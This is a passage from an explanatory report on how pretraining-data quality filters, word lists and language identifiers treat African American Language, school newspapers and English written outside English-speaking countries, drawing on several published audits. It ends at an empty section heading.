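The second kind of score comes from a classifier that learns to tell a reference corpus from ordinary web pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data. It learned from positive examples taken from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to), with unfiltered Common Crawl pages as negative examples.

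The classifier is a logistic regression on word counts. It ignores word order, gives every word a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights on the page and converts the total z to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose the weights of the newsletter's English words add up to +1.2. Tagalog words are probably rarer in the reference corpus than in the raw web, so suppose their weights add up to −1.2. The total is 0, which gives a score of 0.5. The English part alone would have scored 0.77. The classifier doesn't identify which language a word belongs to, so a Tagalog word lowers the page's score in the same way as spam vocabulary.

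OpenAI did not use a fixed cutoff. For each page, its software drew a random number and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. The random numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. In the version OpenAI used, a draw exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^(−α), where α controls the strictness of the filter. OpenAI set α to 9. Replacing x with 1 − s, for a page with score s, gives

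probability of keeping the page = (2 − s)^(−9)

About half of all draws are below 0.08, so a page that scores above 0.92 has a better than even chance of being kept. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few unlike the reference corpus. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used the same rule with α = 3, mainly to get the amount of text its developers needed.

| Score | Kept with α = 9 (GPT-3) | Kept with α = 3 (The Pile) |
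| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

The newsletter has a 2.6% chance of survival under GPT-3's rule. Without the Tagalog it would have had about 15%.

The rule also magnifies differences between groups. Suppose one group of writers has 1,000 pages, a third of them with a score of 0.9, a third with 0.7 and a third with 0.5. A second group also has 1,000 pages, but each scores 0.1 lower, so the average scores are 0.7 and 0.6. GPT-3's rule keeps about 181 pages from the first group and 86 from the second, a ratio of more than two to one. With a less strict setting of α = 3, it would keep 501 and 396.

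A fixed cutoff has a similar effect. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, half a standard deviation apart, a cutoff that keeps 50% of the higher group keeps 31% of the lower one. A cutoff that keeps 10% of the higher group keeps only 3.7% of the lower one. (Whether real groups of writers differ in this way is a question for measurement.)

The reference corpus also had an advantage in training. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the filtered Common Crawl pages only 0.44 times on average. It would therefore have used a page with a score of 0.5 about 0.011 times on average, roughly 300 times less often than a Wikipedia article, ignoring deduplication.

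Other developers have used different reference corpora. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta ran Common Crawl through CCNet's pipeline, including its perplexity model, and then through a classifier trained to separate pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages. Meta discarded every page that the classifier didn't label as a reference. Wikipedia articles cite news sites, journals and official bodies far more often than village newsletters. Meta also added C4, which judges quality mostly by simple rules, so a page that the classifier rejected could still get in through C4, though the newsletter fails C4's language test.

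DCLM's classifier, another fastText model, learned from two collections of questions and answers: OpenHermes 2.5, which consists largely of answers by GPT-4, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers kept the top 10% of pages because this worked best in their tests. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English model, suggests that the classifier may favour a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning, a format common in the tests used to compare language models. It found that keeping only the top 5% of pages makes any test questions that have leaked onto the web about 20 times as common in the training data. A newsletter that reports Saturday's results is unlikely to rank as high as pages in this format, even if it is well written.

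Gopher's developers chose not to train a quality classifier on reference corpora such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit, because the classifier might favour certain demographic groups or "erase certain dialects". They called filtering for quality without this bias an important direction for research.

### Classifiers trained on an AI model's ratings

The third kind of score uses a language model instead of a reference corpus. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024. Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The company then trained a smaller classifier to predict the ratings, ran it on the rest of the corpus and kept pages that scored at least 3. The smaller classifier is necessary because running a large model on every page would cost too much.

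The developer's instructions to the rating model define quality, so a page can be fluent, accurate and useful to its readers and still get a low score. The newsletter contains little that would help a pupil in school, so a perfectly edited version in standard English would probably fail too. This makes the filter's effect harder to describe as a bias against a variety of English. The filter favours a type of page, which puts writers who seldom produce that type at a disadvantage.

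Reflection also used a language model and a handwritten prompt to label pages, but with its own definition of quality. It compared the resulting classifier with DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's on a small set of web pages that it had chosen and labelled by hand to expose particular failures. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Reflection's 0.91. In another test, an AI judge ranked about 100 pages by comparing them in pairs. The judge's ranking had almost no correlation with DCLM's (0.02) and a weak correlation with FineWeb-Edu's (0.37).

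Reflection designed these tests and defined the right answers, so its classifier had an obvious advantage. The results suggest that developers mean different things by "quality". They are weaker evidence that any one developer has measured it correctly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), a study of how crawlers could choose websites, defines "quality" as only a page's predicted usefulness for pretraining.

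### Too predictable or too surprising

Low perplexity makes a detector more likely to flag a text as AI-generated, but it makes a filter more likely to keep the text, because developers use the filter to remove keyword lists and other junk, which have high perplexity. The same person can therefore have one text flagged by a detector for low perplexity and another removed by a filter for high perplexity.

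Suppose the newsletter's editor is also preparing for an English exam and writes a practice essay in short, plain sentences. A detector's language model gives the essay a perplexity of about 12, typical of the TOEFL essays that Al Ali and colleagues measured. A detector that flags anything below 15 would label the essay as AI-written.

The newsletter goes to a Wikipedia-trained filter, which gives much lower probabilities to local names and Tagalog words. With one token per word and invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

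| Words | Number | Average log probability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary English | 200 | −5.0 | −1,000 |
| Local names | 40 | −8.0 | −320 |
| Tagalog | 160 | −9.5 | −1,520 |
| Whole page | 400 | −7.1 | −2,840 |

The newsletter's perplexity is exp(7.1), or about 1,212. If the best third of English pages have perplexities below 300 and the worst third above 800, the newsletter is in the worst third. Its English part alone, names included, has a perplexity of 245 and would be in the best third.

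Each text might have passed the other test:

| Text | Detector (flags below 15) | Wikipedia filter (drops above 800) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam essay | 12, flagged | 260, kept |
| Newsletter | 70, not flagged | 1,212, dropped |

(The two columns aren't comparable, because a 5-gram model has so little context that almost any text surprises it more than it would surprise a larger model.)

This doesn't help the editor, because teachers don't run essays through Wikipedia filters and model developers don't usually run newsletters through detectors designed for essays. No single way of writing solves both problems either. Rarer words would make the essay look more human, but the newsletter, whose rarest words are the names of the editor's neighbours, would need fewer rare words.

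GPT-3's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's don't use perplexity, so the example doesn't apply to them.

### Current pipelines

Most of the old components are still in use. *FLUX* applies Gopher's thresholds from 2021 almost unchanged. *FineWeb2* (2025), which adapts one pipeline to many languages, keeps the requirement of two stop words but makes a separate list for each language from its most frequent words. If *FineWeb2*'s language identifier labelled the newsletter as Tagalog, the page would need two common Tagalog words, which is an easy requirement to meet. This method still depends partly on Wikipedia, and for some languages the Wikipedia text contained so much English that many of the supposed stop words were English too.

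Some developers now use quality scores to decide how many times a page appears in the training data, as well as whether to include it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's open model and its Dolma 3 corpus, calls this quality-aware upsampling. At most a third of the 9.67 billion Common Crawl documents in the Dolma 3 pool went into the final mix. But the developers repeated pages from a collection of mathematical web pages, so the mix contains about four and a half times as many tokens from that collection as the pool did.

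Reflection adopted the same approach for English. It started with 100.8 trillion tokens of general English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, filtering by rules reduced that to 14.9 trillion, and the quality classifier reduced it to 6.7 trillion. To choose the classifier's cutoff, Reflection divided the text into 20 equal tiers by score. Small experiments got the best results from the top three tiers, but larger models did better with the top six. Since the final training run was much larger still, the company kept the top nine. It repeated text in the best tiers up to about twice.

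Under such a scheme, a page with a low score may fall below the cutoff, or it may be kept but have less influence than a page used twice in training. How often a page is used also depends on its language label. Reflection's training made an average of 1.5 passes over its English web text but only 0.7 over its text in other languages. Because Reflection sorts general web pages into English and non-English, a bilingual page no longer has to be dropped when no language dominates, but a non-English label can still reduce how often it is used.

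These details are available because the developers published them, but closed laboratories disclose much less. Lucy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that descriptions of data filtering were sometimes too vague to reproduce or missing altogether, and cited OpenAI as an example. Google's papers on PaLM and Gemini did mention filtering by rules or models. GPT-3's sampling formula is public, but *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had to use a substitute classifier because, it notes, OpenAI released neither the data nor the models. The developers of *Dolma* (2024) also had to reconstruct LLaMA's data processing from Meta's paper. Research on whose text filters remove therefore mostly tests open filters and reconstructions, and outsiders can't check whether the same pages are missing from the training data of the leading commercial models.

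## Do quality filters favour the English of privileged Americans?

To some extent, they do. A reconstruction of GPT-3's filter gave slightly higher scores to school newspapers from richer, better-educated and more urban parts of the United States. Most of the filters tested on African American Language (AAL) scored it below standard English. It is less clear that the filters react to how people write, because they may react to a page's topic, and groups of Americans also differ in what they write about.

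### School newspapers

To test GPT-3's filter on writing by many kinds of Americans in a single genre, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 high school newspaper articles. 1,410 schools had published them from 2010 to 2019, all using the same website template. OpenAI had not released the filter, so the researchers trained a copy from its published description. On new text, the copy distinguished the reference corpus from raw Common Crawl about 92% of the time.

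They then averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The significant effects, on a scale of 0 to 100, were these:

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
| --- | --- |
| Rural share of the county's population 10 points higher | −0.7 |
| Share of local adults with a degree 10 points higher | +0.6 |
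| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is small, but together they can matter. For example, two public schools might each have 16 students per teacher. The first has 2,000 students and is in a city where 70% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000. The second has 500 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts average scores of about 0.37 for the first school and 0.24 for the second, on the filter's scale of 0 to 1. GPT-3's sampling rule would keep 1.2% of articles with the first score and 0.6% of articles with the second.

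These are extreme cases, and the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The association with wealth also depends on which other factors are included. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school, home values were no longer significant. When they instead added the local Republican vote, neither home values nor rural location was significant. Education and school size remained significant in both analyses. The higher scores for public schools also don't fit a simple link between privilege and quality scores.

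The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. This is weak evidence about dialect, because students presumably write most newspaper articles in standard English whatever they speak at home.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the filter encodes a "language ideology", the sociolinguistic term for common, often unspoken beliefs that people use to justify treating some kinds of language as better than others. These beliefs came from the reference corpus. In an open copy of WebText, the collection of pages linked from Reddit, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sources were the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*.

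### Reliable news, exam essays and prize-winning books

A defender of the filter could argue that schools with more resources produce better newspapers. The study can't rule this out because nobody graded the school articles. Gururangan and colleagues instead checked whether the filter's scores matched other standards of quality.

The quality filter did not score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a reputation for accuracy significantly differently from 7,700 articles from unreliable ones. It gave 0.93 to an article which claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than a collection of self-published novels.

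The third test used 12,100 TOEFL essays. The examiners' marks had only a weak correlation with the filter's scores (0.12), while the question that the candidate answered mattered enormously. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are had an average score of 0.74. Essays on whether understanding ideas matters more than learning facts averaged 0.04. Under GPT-3's rule, an essay with the first score is about 50 times as likely to be kept as one with the second. All the candidates were learners of English taking the same exam, so a difference in dialect or schooling is an unlikely explanation. (With no essays by native speakers for comparison, the test can't show whether the filter also penalises learners' English.)

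### A list of forbidden words

The makers of C4 dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscenities, slurs and sexual terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. It filters for offensive content, not quality, but it excludes pages just as a quality filter does. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the list.

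To label the dialect of each page, they used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data about race in the places the tweets came from. They assigned each page to its most probable category:

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the list |
| --- | --- |
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A word list can't detect grammar or accent, so any gap must come from vocabulary. One reason is probably that the list includes a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

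Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion and baby care. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. Most of the pages in this small sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

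In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared the same list with two quality classifiers built like GPT-3's, counting how many mentions of well-known people each filter removed from samples of Common Crawl. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
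| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, pornographic actors were the largest group. Both quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often, and their differences by origin were small and went in both directions. This counts against the idea that quality filters work against every disadvantaged group. However, the study covers only people famous enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database. It also measures who a page is about, which may not reflect who wrote it, as when a journalist in London writes about a Nigerian novelist.

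Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied only harm filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They found that C4's list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. These rates are high because the study included only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The gap could therefore arise partly because the other filters flagged fewer sentences about transgender people, as one of them did.

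Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong.

As with quality filters, outsiders often can't tell which harm filters developers used for current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones disclosed less about filtering than earlier ones. For instance, the reports on Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did not describe how the developers removed harmful text before training.

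### African American Language

The broadest audit of a single dialect is by Deas, Vente and colleagues, in *Data Caricatures*. They used the same tweet-trained classifier to look for AAL in 12 open corpora. These are some of the results:

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAL |
| --- | --- |
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
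| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of African American Language (AAL) in RedPajama-v2 is 200 times that in FineWeb-Edu, but the two corpora also differ in how their makers collected and cleaned the pages. FineWeb is a better baseline because FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that passed a filter for educational value. The share of AAL fell by a factor of about 30 from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu, so a page labelled AAL was about one-thirtieth as likely to pass as the average page.

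Judging by the number of AAL documents in each version of C4, the word list removed 37% of them, close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found. But without the list, AAL's share of C4 would still have been only 0.11%. Most of AAL's scarcity must have other causes, such as C4's strict language identification or the small number of people who publish web pages in AAL.

Deas and colleagues call African American Language (AAL) underrepresented relative to the US population. This comparison is imprecise, since many AAL speakers write in standard English online, and a corpus could reflect the web perfectly and still contain little AAL.

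They then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages labelled AAL and White Mainstream English, their term for the standard variety associated with white Americans. The filters included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and language models that rate pages. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAL pages lower average scores. These averages don't show how many pages each filter would drop at the cutoff a developer would choose.

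Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference corpus. One would expect the opposite if such filters penalised any departure from encyclopaedic prose. But Wikipedia can't fully explain the exceptions, because other filters trained partly on Wikipedia preferred the standard pages.

A more serious complication is that many of the pages labelled AAL were nothing of the kind. Three native speakers of AAL, all with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics, judged 1,054 texts from C4. The more confident the classifier was, the less often they found any features of AAL:

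| Classifier's probability of AAL | Texts in which annotators found AAL |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 23.0% |

Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which resemble words common in AAL tweets.

This undermines the test of the 16 filters, which used only pages with a probability of at least 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, about seven in ten of the "AAL" pages in that test contained no recognisable AAL. Some may have been lists of search terms, which a quality filter is supposed to score low. Mislabelling might also explain the two exceptions, because Wikipedia has many articles about rappers and their albums. Dodge and colleagues' removal rates depend on the same classifier, so they have the same weakness.

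If fewer than half of the pages labelled as AAL contain it, its true share of the corpora could be even lower than the table suggests, unless the classifier also misses many pages that do. It may well miss them, because it labels whole documents and would count a novel with some AAL dialogue as standard English. A separate tool detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as "He be driving". All 17 were rarer after C4's makers applied the word list, which is evidence that the list removed some real AAL as well as junk.

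Among the C4 texts in which annotators found features of African American Language (AAL), they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't look human-written, and others were social media posts in which companies imitated Black slang. About 12% of C4's AAL-labelled documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but their agreement with one another on this was no better than chance.

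Some of the text a filter removes may therefore be no loss to speakers of AAL. A model that learned the dialect from adverts and lyrics would represent their speech poorly, and simply restoring the removed pages would add more adverts and lyrics.

### Dialect or topic?

The main objection to all three audits is that filters respond to a page's topic, genre and length, which differ between groups of writers. A filter could therefore produce a large gap between groups without responding to dialect. Suppose a filter keeps 20% of educational pages and 2% of entertainment pages, whoever wrote them. If 90% of AAL pages and 50% of standard English pages are entertainment, and the rest are educational, the filter keeps 3.8% of the AAL pages and 11% of the standard English pages.

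There is good evidence that a page's topic affects its score. Lucy and colleagues found that classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news and media sites, and suggested that such filters "may optimize for topical domain fit". *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) shows that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about entertainment, business and law. Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of the AAL-labelled pages in C4 to a category of website, but most of those were entertainment. FineWeb-Edu's 30-fold drop in AAL may therefore be largely due to the removal of pages about music and celebrities.

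*Organize the Web* (2025) estimated how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the topics and formats it selects. It sampled pages at random but matched the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces. This achieved 73% and 84% of the filter's benefit on two measures of model performance. For DCLM's classifier, the figures were 56% and 35%. The choice of topics and formats therefore accounts for much of the benefit, particularly with FineWeb-Edu, but both filters also select among pages with the same topic and format. They could be selecting for accuracy, clarity, dialect or something else.

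The three audits differ in how well they answer the objection. The study of school newspapers keeps the genre fixed, but its regression on schools controls for neither topic nor length. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found that articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. If length has the same effect in other articles, a school whose articles are 8% longer would gain as many points as a school in an area where homes cost twice as much. Wealthier schools may score higher simply because they publish longer articles and more national politics.

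Topic is less of a problem for the audit of C4's word list, because the rule is known exactly. It is still unclear how many of the removed AAL pages were pornographic or abusive and how many only contained a forbidden word, because Dodge and colleagues reported the topics of the removed pages overall but not for each dialect.

The test of 16 filters is the most exposed to the objection because the pages labelled AAL and White Mainstream English were not matched by topic, and the AAL pages were shorter, averaging 510 in length compared with 785. In the copy of GPT-3's filter, a length difference of that size alone would account for 5 to 6 points.

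Deas and colleagues compared filter scores for different kinds of African American Language (AAL). Most filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets or song lyrics, and 12 of the 16 scored tweets higher than lyrics. Genre therefore affects the scores even within the dialect. A bias towards longer texts can't explain why tweets outscored lyrics, because the lyrics were more than 20 times as long. The comparison included no conversations, tweets or lyrics in standard English, so it can't show whether the dialect itself lowers a text's score.

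The best evidence that style matters apart from topic comes from a test that did not involve dialect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. They then scored both versions with three current filters that rate educational value from 0 to 5.

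| Filter | Average score, original pages | Average score, rewritten pages | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

Roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing, depending on the filter. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose in all 26 subject areas tested, so a change in topic can't explain the effect.

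The rewriting may have changed more than the style. These filters can process only 512 tokens at a time, so a rewrite that cut clutter or moved the main point to the top could raise the score by changing which text the filter processed. Wikipedia style is also much narrower than standard English, and a Harvard professor's chatty blog would probably score higher if rewritten in that style too. Still, the experiment shows that presentation can change a page's score even when the content stays the same. These filters put people who seldom write like an encyclopaedia at a disadvantage, whatever their dialect.

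The size of the disadvantage depends on the filter. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that two classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and one based on DCLM's, rated as high quality in the same Common Crawl snapshot. Only 368 websites were in the top 1,000 for both. A finding about one filter may therefore not apply to another, and results from the copy of GPT-3's filter are a poor guide to filters that use an AI model's ratings.

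The same before-and-after design could settle whether dialect affects the filters' scores. Researchers would compare the scores each filter gave to pairs of texts with the same content, one in AAL and one in standard English. Speakers of AAL would have to write or check the AAL texts, since a language model asked to imitate the dialect might produce the same caricatures that the annotators found in C4.

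## What happens to English written outside English-speaking countries?

Some pretraining filters, mainly language identifiers, are more likely to remove English written outside English-speaking countries, mainly when it comes from Asia. Quality classifiers do not consistently score pages from the main English-speaking countries higher than pages on the same topic from elsewhere. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the AboutMe study by Lucy and colleagues, which sorted websites by country, not by the owner's first language.

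### Locating 10.3 million websites

Lucy and colleagues looked for pages where website owners describe themselves by searching 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for web addresses containing terms such as *about-me*, *about-us* or *bio*. They found 10.3 million websites with such a page. They used this page to learn about each site's owner, then ran one other randomly chosen page from the same site through the filters.

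To locate each site, a program called Mordecai3 found the place names on its about page, looked them up in a geographic database and used the surrounding words to choose between candidates, so "Alexandria, Virginia" counted as American, not Egyptian. Each site was then assigned the country its about page mentioned most often. This method identified a country for 63% of sites, whereas national domains such as .uk would have covered only 10%.

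Lucy and colleagues checked 200 "About" pages by hand and put the accuracy of the country labels at 91%, but a label counted as accurate if the page mentioned a place in that country. A firm may mention the countries it ships to more often than its own, and only 79.5% of sites came from the country they mentioned most. About a fifth of the labels may therefore be wrong about a site's origin.

A second program used pronouns and personal names to separate individuals from organisations, which owned three-quarters of the sites. To identify individuals' occupations and other social roles, the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a model to pick out the roles in phrases such as "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". In a test, about 86% of the words it picked out were roles, and it found about 94% of all the roles.

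The sample is heavily American, with 3 million sites from the United States compared with 803,000 from the United Kingdom, 335,000 from India, 139,000 from China and 30,000 from Nigeria.

### Removal rates by region

The ten filters were Gopher's rules, four quality classifiers with different reference corpora, CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity model and four language identifiers. Lucy and colleagues ran each one separately. Because developers use very different cutoffs, Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages for most of the models. Two identifiers, CLD2 and langdetect, gave so many pages the same score that the possible cutoffs nearest to 10% removed 5.2% and 8.7% of pages.

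CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Since it removed 5.2% of all pages, the Eastern Asian rate was probably around 12%. Gopher's rules removed more pages, but the gap between regions was smaller. They removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern America and Northern Europe. In every region, they most often removed pages for being too short.

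Topic explains part of the gap. Lucy and colleagues grouped the sites into 50 topics, and 29% of Eastern Asian sites fell into one about equipment and production. CLD2 removed 13% of the pages in that topic and about 5% of the rest. A region with that mix of topics would lose about 7.3% of its pages even if location made no difference. That is 1.4 times the overall rate, well short of the gap Lucy and colleagues found.

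They also ran a regression for each of the nine filters that produce a score, to separate the effect of location from the effects of topic, length and type of owner. The table uses the regression coefficients to compare pages that differ only in location. The gaps are in standard deviations of each filter's scores, and a positive gap means the American page scores higher.

| Filter | US page minus Asian page | US page minus African page | Best topic minus worst topic |
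| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fastText (language) | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| CLD2 (language) | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| CLD3 (language) | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| langdetect (language) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Classifier: Reddit-linked pages | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.16 |
| Classifier: pages Wikipedia cites | −0.03 | −0.06 | 1.04 |
| Classifier: copy of GPT-3's | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.98 |
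| Classifier: Wikipedia | −0.16 | −0.14 | 0.67 |

All four language identifiers give Asian pages the lowest scores. With the quality classifiers, topic affects scores far more than place does, and three of the four score American pages slightly lower than comparable Asian ones. Lucy and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps a Korean institute that chooses to publish in English takes more care over its pages than the average American business does.

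The African figures may not hold for Nigerian English. South Africa supplied more than twice as many sites as Nigeria, and an average for the continent could hide differences between the two countries.

Even the clearest effects are small for any one page. Doubling a page's length raised its fastText score by 0.21 standard deviations, slightly more than the gap between American and Asian pages. All the factors together explained 17.5% of the variation in fastText's scores and less than 1% of the variation in CLD2's.

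### Foreign names and mixed languages

Developers usually apply language identification to a whole page. Lucy and colleagues also applied it to single paragraphs, and found that regions with lower English scores tended to have more paragraphs classified as non-English (an average correlation of −0.79). When they read some of these paragraphs, they found two causes.

Some paragraphs were in English but full of foreign names. For example, a tailor's website might include the sentence "Visit Nguyen Thi Hoa at 14 Hang Bac, Hoan Kiem, Hanoi." English readers can follow it, but its only English words are *visit* and *at*, so a language identifier that relies on short strings of letters could easily label it Vietnamese. Product names cause the same problem.

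Language identifiers also make mistakes on short, informal English without foreign names. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) examined 300 tweets labelled as non-English and found only 3 clearly in another language. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) gives two tweets in African American Language that a popular identifier labelled as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. Web pages are longer than tweets, so such errors are probably rarer on them.

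Other paragraphs really were in another language, usually one spoken in the region, such as Chinese in Eastern Asia or Spanish in Latin America. If a hostel in Kraków gives directions in English and then repeats them in Polish, the identifier correctly detects that half the page is not English, but a filter that drops the page loses the English half too.

Dropping the tailor's page is a mistake, but whether a filter should drop the hostel's page depends on what the developer wants in the corpus. Lucy and colleagues don't report how many low scores came from each cause, so it is unclear how much of the Asian gap consists of errors. They also had to limit the study to pages that fastText had scored above 0.5 for English. This would have excluded many pages split evenly between two languages, so the study probably understates the losses.

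The Wikipedia perplexity model seems to react to some of the same things as the identifiers. It ranked the 50 topics in a similar order to fastText (a correlation of 0.86), but much less like the classifier trained on Wikipedia (0.38). A model trained on English Wikipedia assigns low probability to foreign names and words, which may be why the perplexity model also gave Asian pages low scores.

Languages close to English are even harder to identify. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives the Nigerian Pidgin sentence "abeg, you fit help me?" ("please, can you help me?"). An identifier has a fair chance of distinguishing this sentence from English, but a formal line such as a date of birth can be identical in both languages. An English filter might therefore keep formal Pidgin and drop informal Pidgin. In *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (2025), two identifiers disagreed about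 76,007 tweets. The second relabelled many English tweets as te reo Māori, including some that were mostly English.

Some pipelines remove mixed text on purpose. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) needed pure samples of several languages for an experiment, so it dropped every sentence with a code-mixing index above 5. The usual formula, leaving out numbers and other words that belong to no language, is

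index = 100 × (1 − words in the main language / all words)

A 15-word Indonesian sentence with one English word scores 6.7 and is dropped. The rule removed about 48 million sentences from the Indonesian data. A chatbot developer would have no reason to be so strict, but the number gives an idea of how often people mix languages online. Newer language identifiers can label each word separately, as *MixLID* (2026) does, or take the text's country into account, as Dunn and Edwards-Brown (2024) propose in *Geographically-Informed Language Identification*.

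### National income, owners and occupations

Quality filters do not seem to simply favour pages from rich, powerful countries. Lucy and colleagues found weak correlations between a country's GDP and its average score on three filters, but these depended entirely on China, which has a very large economy and often had the lowest scores. Without China, no filter showed a significant relationship.

They also divided countries into four groups by the status of English, from the five "core" English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand) to those where it has no official role. They had expected the first group to score highest, but the groups' scores overlapped considerably. Topic may again be part of the reason. Travel, for instance, was the most common topic among Northern African sites, and tour companies write for foreigners.

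Organisations' pages did worse than individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected them to do better because organisations can afford editors. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Keeping only the top 10% of pages by fastText score retained 8% of organisations' pages and 17% of individuals'. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and contained more "words" without letters, such as prices. Individuals still did better within most topics on every scoring filter except the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites.

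Pages by people in more prestigious jobs scored slightly higher on the four quality classifiers and the perplexity model. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the differences in scores between occupations. Prestige had no significant relationship with the language identifiers' scores. The prestige ratings came from an American survey and may not fit other countries.

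Topic could also explain much of this. The copy of GPT-3's classifier put 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth and 38% of news correspondents' pages in its top tenth. Its reference corpus contains plenty of journalism and presumably little about home inspection. The classifier trained on Wikipedia put about 20% of pages by people who call themselves "momma" in its bottom tenth, and encyclopaedias have few articles in the style of a parenting blog.

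### Location and first language

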